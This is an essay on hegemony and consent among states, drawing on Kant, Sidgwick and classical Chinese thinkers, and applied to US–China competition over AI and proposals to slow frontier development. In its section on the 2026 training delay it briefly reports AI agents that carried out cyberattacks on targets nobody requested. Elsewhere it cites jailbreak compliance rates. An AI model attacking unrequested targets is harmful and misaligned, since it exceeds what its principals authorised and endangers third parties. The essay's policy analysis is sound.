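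The objection is harder to apply to states than to individuals, because some states dominate their own citizens. A dictator who complains that a foreign power dominates his government is asking for a freedom that he denies to his subjects. According to Dorothea Gädeke (2016), Pettit therefore gives a valid claim not to be dominated only to representative states, those fit to speak for their people. On his view, oppressive or ineffective states have no such claim in their own right.

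This seems to let a hegemon dominate a dictatorship and claim that it is reducing domination overall, because the people would be freer as a result. But in *The Domination of States*, Gädeke argues that a power that dominates a state also dominates its people, even when the state does not represent them, because it controls their most basic collective power, the power to constitute their own political order. Gädeke denies that a gain in individuals' freedom from domination can justify this.

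Gädeke's argument is strongest against a hegemon that decides which government another country should have, as Kristol and Kagan hoped the United States eventually would in Iran, Cuba and China. It is less persuasive as a ban on all hegemony. People in a brutal dictatorship may have no practical power to shape their own government, and they might reasonably accept some foreign domination to escape a worse kind at home. But even if they were less dominated overall, they would risk being unable to end it, because people can sometimes overthrow their own dictator but can't overthrow a government on another continent.

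Immanuel Kant gave an older warning in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on how states might end war. Kant regarded the existence of many independent states as itself a condition of war, unless a federation prevented the fighting, but he thought this better than one superior power absorbing them all into a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose force as the territory under a government grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that stifled what was good and then collapsed into anarchy, ending any peace it had brought.

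Kant wrote that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world if it could, so he did not assume that a would-be world monarch had bad motives. But he thought that peace under a despot came from weakening everyone else, and he called despotism the burial ground of freedom. The peace he wanted would rest on a balance among powers in lively competition. Similarly, he thought a good constitution could work within a state even for a race of intelligent devils, because it would set their selfish aims against each other. Benevolent hegemony instead removes the opposing powers and relies on the remaining one not to act selfishly.

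Kant was writing about states merging under a single ruler, whereas a hegemon leaves other governments in place. His claim that laws weaken with distance is also more an assertion than an argument. His warning therefore applies more strongly the closer a hegemon comes to controlling what other governments do, and it is not an objection to every dominant state.

### The reply from weak states

Defenders of hegemony have a good reply to the republicans. Without a hegemon, weak states would not be free, because they would be at the mercy of the nearest strong neighbour. Iraq, which annexed Kuwait in 1990, did it more harm than American influence was likely to do. A small country might sensibly prefer a distant protector, even one that could raise tariffs on its exports, if the alternative is a neighbour that could annex it.

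Sidgwick's work supports this reply up to a point. He thought that war between very unequal states would lose almost all its moral character unless the fear of intervention by other states restrained the stronger side. Without that fear, war would no longer punish wrongdoing and would let the strong do as they liked. Small states therefore need a powerful state that is willing to intervene.

But the reply has the same limitation as the defence of policy A. It shows that having a protector is better than having none, but leaves open whether an unchecked protector is better than one that must answer to those it protects. Sidgwick himself preferred purely defensive leagues, which he hoped would prepare the way for a federation of civilised states. Such a league might be slow to act, or might fail without one very strong member, so a state in immediate danger can't always wait for it.

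The check that Sidgwick described is also missing for the hegemon itself. Fear that other states will intervene may restrain a regional bully, but a state that can defeat any likely coalition has no such fear. A small country with a dangerous neighbour can still be right to accept the hegemon's help, but it would also be right to ask for a treaty that lets it leave the arrangement.

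## Humane authority and hegemony in Chinese thought

In the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), rival kingdoms fought for supremacy over much of what is now China, and scholars advised their rulers on how to win. Kallio (2026) explains in *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order* that political thinkers assumed one ruler should eventually unite "all under Heaven" (*tianxia*). They disagreed about how that ruler should do it and how a strong state should treat weaker ones.

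Ancient Chinese thinkers had three terms for a state's power over others. *Wang*, or humane authority, is leadership that others follow because it is moral and trustworthy. *Ba*, or hegemony, is dominance backed by allies who trust the leader to keep its word. *Qiang* is rule by force, in which a state takes whatever territory it can. These translations mostly follow Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, who revived the terms for modern politics and calls *qiang* tyranny.

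A *wang* and a *ba* could both be hegemons in the general sense, since each may use superior power to set rules for others. But in modern Chinese politics the word for hegemony, which contains *ba*, is pejorative, so a Chinese official can condemn hegemony and still want China to lead.

### Mencius and Xunzi on the *ba*

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, had a low opinion of the *ba*. In the Chinese Text Project's translation of *Gong Sun Chou I*, he defines a *ba* as a ruler who uses force under a pretence of benevolence, which takes a large state. A true king practises benevolence and can start with a small state, as Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, supposedly did with seventy *li* (about thirty kilometres). Mencius says people yield to force because they are too weak to resist, but yield to virtue gladly.

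Ikenberry's account of American alliances had trouble telling consent from dependence. Nobody can observe consent directly, but Mencius described signs of it that an observer could check. If a ruler appoints able officials and keeps taxes light, scholars, merchants and farmers from other states will want to move to his country. Their own rulers will struggle to make them attack him, because they will think of him as a parent. On this view, a state wins foreign followers mainly by governing well at home.

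One of Mencius's disciples objected that King Wen of Zhou had been a model of virtue and lived to nearly a hundred, yet died before his influence had spread through the whole kingdom. Mencius answered that the old dynasty had still had loyal families and capable ministers. He said the state of Qi could succeed much more easily in his own day because it already had the land and the people, and misgovernment elsewhere had made everyone desperate for something better. His answer is reasonable, but he concedes that virtue works faster for a ruler who is already powerful.

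Duke Huan of Qi, who ruled in the seventh century BCE, was the standard example of a *ba*. The Zhou king was still everyone's overlord in theory but could no longer keep order. 5000yan's *Duke Huan of Qi* recounts that in 679 BCE the duke called a meeting of the rulers of Song, Chen, Cai and Zhu and became leader of their alliance. When Song later broke the agreement, he and several other states attacked it in the king's name. He also rescued allies from tribal raids and led a campaign against Chu, a large state to the south.

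Mencius would call the duke's service to the king a pretence, since it made the duke the most powerful man in China. When a disciple asked Mencius whether he could match the achievements of Guan Zhong, the duke's chief minister, Mencius took the comparison as an insult. He thought Guan Zhong had accomplished very little despite having his ruler's complete confidence for many years.

Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, judged the same record more favourably. In a passage Yan quotes in *How Do Xunzi and Kautilya Ponder Interstate Politics?*, Xunzi concedes that the *ba* rulers had not perfected their virtue, but says their subjects and allies could rely on them because they kept their agreements even when this was unprofitable. He thought this was how Duke Huan and four later rulers, all from states he considered backward, had come to dominate the other states.

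The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BCE, tells a story that shows what such reliability might involve. Duke Huan had defeated the small state of Lu and was about to receive some of its land when a Lu general held a dagger to him and demanded that he give back what he had taken. The duke agreed but, once safe, wanted to break his promise and kill the general. Guan Zhong persuaded him that the other rulers' trust was worth more than the land. The duke returned the land, and two years later the other rulers accepted him as their leader.

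Guan Zhong's advice was prudent, but it does not show that he or the duke cared about Lu. Mencius would therefore deny that the duke was benevolent, while Xunzi could answer that Lu still got its land back. Confucius had praised Guan Zhong's lasting achievements without admiring his character, according to a review of Sungmoon Kim's *Theorizing Confucian Virtue Politics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the book, Kim, a political theorist, adds that even Mencius ranked the *ba* above a tyrant.

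Xunzi opposed *qiang* on practical as well as moral grounds. A state that storms a city kills many of its inhabitants, so the survivors hate the conqueror and become more eager to fight. The state also loses many of its own soldiers, so its people become less willing to fight. It gains land, but the inhabitants flee, so it must defend more territory with fewer means.

The kingdom of Qin was a test of this argument. Xunzi describes visiting Qin in *Strong States*, a chapter of his book available from the Chinese Text Project. He admired its honest officials and efficient court, but thought it lived in constant fear that the other states would unite against it. He advised it to work on gaining trust instead of land. Qin ignored this kind of advice and conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, but its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years. Xunzi was arguably right that force was a poor foundation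 for lasting rule, though the collapse came too late to help the states Qin had destroyed.

### Yan Xuetong's moral realism

Yan calls his theory moral realism. Like Gilpin, he is a realist, and he thinks a state's material strength determines its interests. A superpower, for example, has an interest in who controls distant sea lanes, while a small landlocked country can do little about them. But how a state pursues its interests depends on its leadership, and Yan thinks the type of leadership largely determines whether other states will follow.

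Yan's favourite evidence is the first Trump administration. Yan and Fang (2024) point out in *Interstate Leadership, Moral Realism, and their Critics* that it inherited the same resources as the Obama administration and used them very differently. Yan adds that American democratic institutions had hardly changed either, so they could not explain why American leadership had deteriorated. The comparison suggests that leaders matter, but it doesn't show that institutions are unimportant, because institutions also determine who becomes a leader.

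In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan sorts international leadership into four types, based on whether the leading state keeps its promises and whether it applies the same principles to friends and rivals.

| | Consistent principles | Double standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | Humane authority | Hegemony |
| **Untrustworthy** | Tyranny | Anemocracy |

A hegemon in this narrower sense defends its allies as promised, but might punish a rival for building nuclear weapons while overlooking an ally that does the same. A tyranny consistently relies on force, so other states at least know what to expect. Anemocracy, from the Greek for "wind", is leadership that breaks its promises and keeps changing its principles.

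Trustworthiness is the minimum for good leadership in this scheme. Yan thinks it is fairly easy to achieve, because keeping promises demands less of a great power than generosity does. Humane authority requires more. *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy* (Yan 2016) gives the example of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Yan thought a humane authority would not simply impose sanctions. He thought that if North Korea is not allowed such weapons, China and the United States should guarantee its security in return for giving them up.

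### How a weaker state could overtake a hegemon

Yan argues that better leadership lets a rising state displace a hegemon that has a bigger economy, better technology and a stronger army. The rising state reforms faster at home and wins more followers abroad, while the hegemon stagnates and drives its followers away. If the gap in leadership is large enough, Yan writes in the 2019 book, "the power disparity between the two states reverses" (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Hegemony As Euphemism*).

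An earlier version of the theory quantified this. Kallio adapts a table from Yan's 2011 book that scores hard power (military and economic) and soft power (political and cultural) from 1 to 3, and multiplies the two scores to get a state's total power. Suppose a hegemon scores 3 for hard power and 2 for soft power, while a rising state scores 2 and 3. Both have a total of 6. If the hegemon starts to break its promises and its soft power falls to 1, its total drops to 3, even though its hard power hasn't changed.

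The same arithmetic explains why Yan disagrees with Mencius's claim that a good ruler can start with seventy *li*. In Yan's scoring, morality multiplies strength but cannot replace it, so a state that scores 3 on soft power but only 1 on hard power has a total of 3, no better than a tyranny's.

The numbers illustrate the theory but do not test it. A test would require measuring the quality of a state's leadership before seeing whether others followed. If the main evidence of good leadership is that a state gained followers, then using good leadership to explain why they followed is circular.

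The mechanism is still plausible. alicemaz, in *china's rise and xunist realism*, summarises it as a kind of consent that smaller states can withdraw from a capricious leader and give to a rising one. Events since 2025 fit part of this account. Kallio notes that Canada and many European countries have begun to revive their relations with China. But this falls far short of accepting Chinese leadership, and a country that has lost faith in one great power may prefer to follow neither.

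Yan and Fang also describe a stage at which nobody leads. A declining hegemon struggles to supply the goods it used to, but loses authority if it stops. The rising state still lacks the resources to replace them, and if it tries to lead, the hegemon will try to contain it. This resembles Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, except that in Yan and Fang's account the rising state has a good reason to hold back.

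Yan advised China to make formal alliances, which its government had rejected since 1982. In 2016 he counted Pakistan as China's only real ally. He wanted China to spend less on economic aid and more on military aid, because loans alone would not change its relations with other countries. This advice fits Xunzi's *ba*, who collects allies, better than the king, whose good government attracts everyone.

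### Criticisms and Yan's answers

A chapter in a volume that Yan co-edited, *The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* (2024), objects that Yan's conception of morality is instrumental. This conception judges a government by how well its policies serve the nation's interests and capabilities, and leaves out justice and care for their own sake. The chapter also argues that Yan misses a distinction in Xunzi between morality as duties and morality as virtues. Duke Huan did his duty when he returned Lu's land, but a virtuous ruler would have returned it without Guan Zhong having to persuade him.

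This distinction matters to a weaker state. A leader that keeps its promises only because a good reputation is useful may stop when it no longer needs followers, while a virtuous leader might continue to keep them. Yan includes fairness and justice among his principles, but he recommends them mostly as a way for China to succeed.

His work suggests the reply that he is explaining why states gain and lose authority, which requires only that others value moral conduct. He also thinks few rulers are capable of great virtue, so it is more realistic to ask for reliability. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives other countries little reassurance.

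The British scholar Barry Buzan finds much of value in moral realism but complains that Yan says little about how the right leaders are to reach power. Yan does address how to correct leaders once they are in power. He considers imperial China's remonstration officials, who could criticise the emperor to his face without punishment, a more efficient way to correct strategic mistakes than free speech. But these officials served the emperor, so a foreign country he had wronged would have needed one of them to take up its case.

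The most serious objection to the theory is that it could excuse a new hegemony. Yan thinks hierarchy among states is necessary, though he thinks the strongest should follow stricter rules than the rest. China Books Review's *Follow the leader* objects to his view that treating unequal states as equals amounts to the law of the jungle, and detects a lingering belief in a tributary order, in which lesser rulers paid tribute to the Chinese emperor in return for protection and trading rights. Kallio warns that China might practise hegemony behind a show of humane authority. Imperial governments set a precedent by praising Confucian benevolence for centuries while keeping many of Qin's harsh laws.

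Yan does not always defend Beijing. He argues that humane authority requires a state to follow the same values at home and abroad, and wrote in 2019 that the Chinese government was "conflicted in this regard", as The Diplomat's *China's Liberal Hawk* reports. He has publicly criticised young Chinese people for looking down on other countries. He also says that contemporary Chinese official documents have quoted Confucius and Mencius but never Xunzi, so it would be a mistake to read moral realism as government policy.

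The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has a more ambitious proposal, to revive *tianxia* as a way of organising the whole world for the common good instead of starting from separate nation states with rival interests. William Callahan argued in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that this would replace one hegemony with another by updating imperial China's hierarchy. Kallio similarly argues that such schemes in general promise harmony but need a centre. Zhao could reply that the centre need not be China, but whoever occupied it would still have to decide what the common good required.

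### Chinese conduct by the same standard

Yan's test is whether a humane authority treats small countries as it would want a stronger one to treat it. China has often not treated its neighbours this way. It threatens to invade Taiwan. In a 2019 review for The Diplomat, Pär Nyrén recalls that China had threatened to attack the Philippines and Vietnam over oil drilling in the South China Sea. It had also punished South Korea for hosting an American missile defence system. In a survey the year before, about half of South Koreans called China the greatest threat to peace on the Korean peninsula, and only a third named North Korea.

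In 2016, Yan argued that China's South China Sea policy was not too assertive, because it was only meant to safeguard China's interests and only two of more than thirty neighbours had major disputes with China there. The first argument is weak by his own standard, since tyrannies also safeguard their interests. The small number of disputes does little to excuse the policy either, because other countries learn from how a leader treats its few opponents how it would treat them if they opposed it.

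China has won more support further away. Kallio reports that over a hundred countries, mostly in the Global South, have endorsed its "one China principle", under which Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. He leaves open whether they did so out of respect or for economic reasons. He also finds China's behaviour more predictable than that of the United States at present. But predictability is only part of what Xunzi meant by trust, since punishment can be predictable too. South Korea, for example, can predict quite accurately that China will punish it for hosting certain weapons.

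### China's offer on AI

The Chinese government presents its AI diplomacy as opposition to hegemony. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it condemned technological monopolies and the use of coercion to disrupt AI supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls on chips. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and left the details to talks with countries that wanted to join.

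The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. The plan describes AI as a potential international public good and calls for more data centres and clean power, open-source development, common technical standards and safety rules, with a central role for the United Nations. It also promises to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

Much of this would be useful to a country that lacks both advanced chips and the money to train its own models. But the plan does not commit China to a specific amount of money or compute. Compute and access to hosted models also remain club goods, even if AI is described as a public good.

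China's diplomatic results are easier to see than its material ones. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on helping developing countries with AI, which China drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. A year later, China's broader Global Governance Initiative listed AI among the areas where international rules were most lacking. Kallio found little to criticise in its wording except a lack of concrete proposals. As of late 2026, the most substantial Chinese contribution is probably the open-weight models that anyone can download and run, but these come from companies pursuing their own commercial strategies.

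China has also used the kind of leverage it condemns. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals whose supply it dominates and which many electronic products need. The rules required licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, and officials were to review uses in advanced chips case by case. China suspended the rules the next month after a deal with the United States. It could fairly say that it was responding to American controls with similar ones, but its rules also applied to countries that had imposed none.

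A government deciding whether to join the proposed organisation should therefore look at its rules on disputes. Duke Huan gained followers by giving back land he could have kept. The closest equivalent would be a binding promise that members keep their access to Chinese chips, materials and hosted models even when they are in a dispute with Beijing, but the Action Plan contains no such promise.

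## The case for one state or alliance leading in AI

The American government openly wants to dominate AI, although the Chinese government condemns hegemony in the field. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump wrote that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Other supporters of American leadership have different aims. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that other countries could join. Anthropic has argued for a lead of one to two years, partly because it would help the United States bargain with China.

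### Two essays from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would compress decades of military research into a few years. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and just founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he stood to gain if people believed his forecasts. He compared the likely effect to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

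Aschenbrenner did not expect a treaty to prevent a race for this advantage. If a few months' lead is enough to win, a country could sign the treaty, cheat for a few months and win, and every other country would know this. He wanted an alliance of democracies to have a "healthy lead" of about two years so that it could use part of that time for safety. An alliance 24 months ahead could pause for 6 months to make sure it controls its systems and still be 18 months ahead, while one only 2 months ahead would end up 4 months behind.

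Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, gain military superiority through AI, and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, replied that the entente would be racing to build something nobody knew how to control, and that beating China would protect no one if the entente lost control of its own AI. He preferred to develop more limited AI tools under binding safety standards.

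The strongest case for a leader has four premises. First, several companies in at least two countries can build powerful AI, and none of them can prevent it by abstaining, so the world needs protection from AI accidents and from governments that would use AI to attack or repress people. Second, a leader with time to spare can slow down without losing its place, and can get rivals to accept limits they would refuse from an equal. Third, voters, courts and journalists make a democracy more likely than a dictatorship to use this position well. Fourth, other countries have some protection against the leading group if they keep their sovereignty and can join it. The White House, Amodei and Anthropic differ most over the last two premises.

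### American dominance

The White House mainly describes what Americans would gain. According to the website of its *AI Action Plan*, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and get broad economic and security benefits, and American victory will bring a golden age "for the American people". *America's AI Action Plan* also commits the government to spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide.

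*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, explicitly compares America with other countries. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, and ends by describing the president's policies for keeping America ahead.

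The economists also claimed benefits for America's partners. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7 group of rich democracies. But those figures end in the third quarter of 2025 and the partnership began that December, so it can't have caused the difference. They also counted the European Union's promise to buy $40 billion of American AI chips among the president's achievements, though it was part of the one-sided trade deal Europe accepted in July 2025.

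This is a plan for a hegemon of Gilpin's kind, which leads because it profits from leading, though its partners may profit too. Supporters could defend the plan on impartial grounds by arguing that some country will set the standards and that China would set worse ones. Like Kagan's "compared with whom?", this argument doesn't address other countries' demand for a say in the standards. The plan's goal of unchallenged dominance also conflicts directly with premise 4.

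### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes a coalition of countries that would freely share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. Members would test AI models to compatible standards, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and coordinate their response to job losses. Amodei also wants them to share the benefits of AI, for example by harmonising their rules on new medicines so that patients get AI-designed drugs sooner.

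Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Amodei's proposed safeguards for the United States include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Each member would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

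This version supports premise 3 with rules as well as trust. But Amodei proposes the safeguards because American law lacks them. For instance, government agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with companies and analyse it in bulk. The United States would therefore have to change its laws to qualify for a coalition it is supposed to lead, and the other members could hardly expel it if it didn't.

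America's partners in the coalition would have some influence, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are essential to the chip supply chain. An American government that mistreated its partners could lose access to what those companies make. Most countries outside the coalition have no such leverage. Amodei wants to make staying out "less and less attractive", so a poor country might join because it had no good alternative. Its membership would then be weak evidence of consent, as it was for the European governments that asked for American protection after 1945.

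The plan also requires the United States to keep denying chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and firmly enforcing export controls, and predicts a middle path. Allies may hesitate to give up Chinese customers if Washington might later grant China the same access in a deal.

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks a coalition of democracies is the wrong international body for the job. Ryan (2026) points out in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival countries, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. In Amodei's plan, developing countries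 only receive benefits, although weak hospitals and cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed. Ryan wants the United Nations to begin work on verification, and a body with broader membership to have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

Amodei could answer that a universal body might take too long or never agree. The history Ryan recounts gives this answer some support. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan sensibly concludes that work on AI verification should start early, but that doesn't stop a powerful country from withdrawing.

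A stronger objection is that the coalition's ban on repression would exclude the Chinese government as it now rules. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented developers pursuing frontier AI. The members would therefore still need a separate agreement with the country whose cooperation on safety matters most. Amodei accepts this and has since called for coordination with China alongside export controls.

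### A lead to bargain with

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, tighter controls have put American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. They have smuggled chips, rented computers abroad, and trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called "distillation".

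Anthropic wants the American government to stop these practices and promote exports of American AI. These policies would help Anthropic's business, because it sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese developers. Its claim that Chinese companies keep up largely by evading American rules also supports the policies it wants.

Anthropic wants an American lead partly to keep the best tools of repression from the Chinese government, which already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. Frontier models could let a government control its people with far fewer human enforcers. But in Anthropic's preferred future, China gets the capabilities of the 2028 American models in 2029 or 2030. The lead would therefore delay such tools by a year or two and would do nothing about the older ones already in use.

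A lead of that length would be more useful against attacks on other countries. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged per month in 2025. If an aggressive government had built such a model first, it could have exploited those flaws before anyone repaired them. The repairs are also close to a public good, because everyone who updates Firefox gets them, including people in China.

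Anthropic's other political reason is leverage. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Aschenbrenner went further in 2024, proposing that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits.

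In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if doing so leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to hold China back, but should use the threat to get an agreement that limits both countries.

Salib's objection is serious because China could not enforce the promise Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make. Once the United States had won, it could interfere in China's affairs whenever it liked and, on Ikenberry's theory, would have little reason to limit itself. A larger American lead therefore puts more pressure on China to sign but gives it less reason to trust the promise. China might prefer to attack American data centres while it still could. Aschenbrenner foresaw this danger and proposed the deal partly to avoid it.

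Aschenbrenner also cited nuclear weapons as proof that his approach works, since the United States had offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and got no such agreement from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal when it helped write the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Smaller countries accepted an unequal bargain, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but the Soviet Union, the main rival, joined as a near equal.

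Some agreements may not need a large lead. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, when American models were rarely more than a year ahead. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than a limit on development, so this is only modest evidence that China would accept a more demanding agreement.

Anthropic says it wants a "near-term" lead, but in its preferred future the lead is still growing in 2028, as American success attracts partners and talented researchers who extend it. Chinese leaders who read this could reasonably doubt that the United States would ever trade its advantage away.

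### Who can afford to slow down

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It notes that by 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

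These figures show a real difference in safeguards, but they don't show that a lead caused it. American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, so they have also been in a close race. Their customers, their governments or their own beliefs about risk may explain why they took more care.

Competition among American companies also makes it hard to use a national lead for safety work. Suppose one American company is 2 months ahead of another, and the second is 9 months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the first company stops for 3 months to work on safety, its American rival overtakes it. If both stop for 3 months, the United States is still 8 months ahead of China. Export controls can widen the gap with China, but they don't give either American company a reason to stop first.

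In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of these companies also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress.

Some critics think Anthropic adds to this pressure. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and other companies copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best current practices are inadequate. Amodei could reply that others would be racing anyway, which is probably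 true but doesn't show that they would be racing as fast.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This point about control is close to Tegmark's objection. Defenders of a lead can answer it only if the leader uses the extra time to make its AI controllable.

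### The 2026 training delay

By September 2026, Amodei had decided the industry needed more time, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies in democracies to slow down together, with government help where the law made this difficult, so that the United States would keep its lead.

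Other major developers supported the call, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In UnHerd, Leavy (2026) called the plan "a gift to China". Opponents of caution can always make this kind of criticism. A lead is valuable because it lets the leader slow down to work on safety, but the reasons for wanting a lead are also reasons not to slow down.

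On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

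Anthropic also paused some model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because it is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) instead considers how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while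 the training run waits. The group has its own agenda, which is to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

The waiting periods impressed the group more. It estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by about a third of a year, well short of Amodei's "extra year or two".

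The estimate of 2 to 3 days does not measure how much safer the next model will be. Better security could matter far more than a few days if it prevents a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. But if the delay sets Anthropic back so little, Anthropic did not need a large national lead to accept it. The decision is therefore weak evidence that leaders use their leads to be cautious, even if it was sincere.

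The delay may not have cost Anthropic much money either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Shares rise for many reasons, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs. Another thought an employee would expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover, because doing so would be so serious.

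A large lead matters most if safety requires a delay that is too long for companies in a close race but short enough to fit within the lead. Companies in a close race can manage a delay of a few weeks, as Anthropic has. If Amodei is right that a year or two is needed, the present American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short, and the delay would use up most or all of even the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead Anthropic or Aschenbrenner proposed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

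## The case for shared or balanced control of AI

A hegemon is worth accepting only if it does better than the alternatives. Even a country with a two-year lead in AI might have to negotiate with its main rival to get enough time for safety work, which is a reason to consider arrangements without a leader. Governments could build the most powerful systems together, rivals could stop each other from pulling far ahead, or countries without leading AI developers could use their bargaining power to win access to these systems and restraint from the countries building them.

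### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body take over the technology. His speech, available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), described an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce dangerous amounts of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence.

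The Baruch Plan would have simplified inspection by allowing only an international Authority to run atomic plants. Finding any other plant would have been enough to prove a violation, whereas inspectors of government-run plants would have had to judge what each one was for. The plan would also have made the Authority, rather than the United States, the world leader in atomic research, because Baruch thought it might otherwise fail to recognise misuse.

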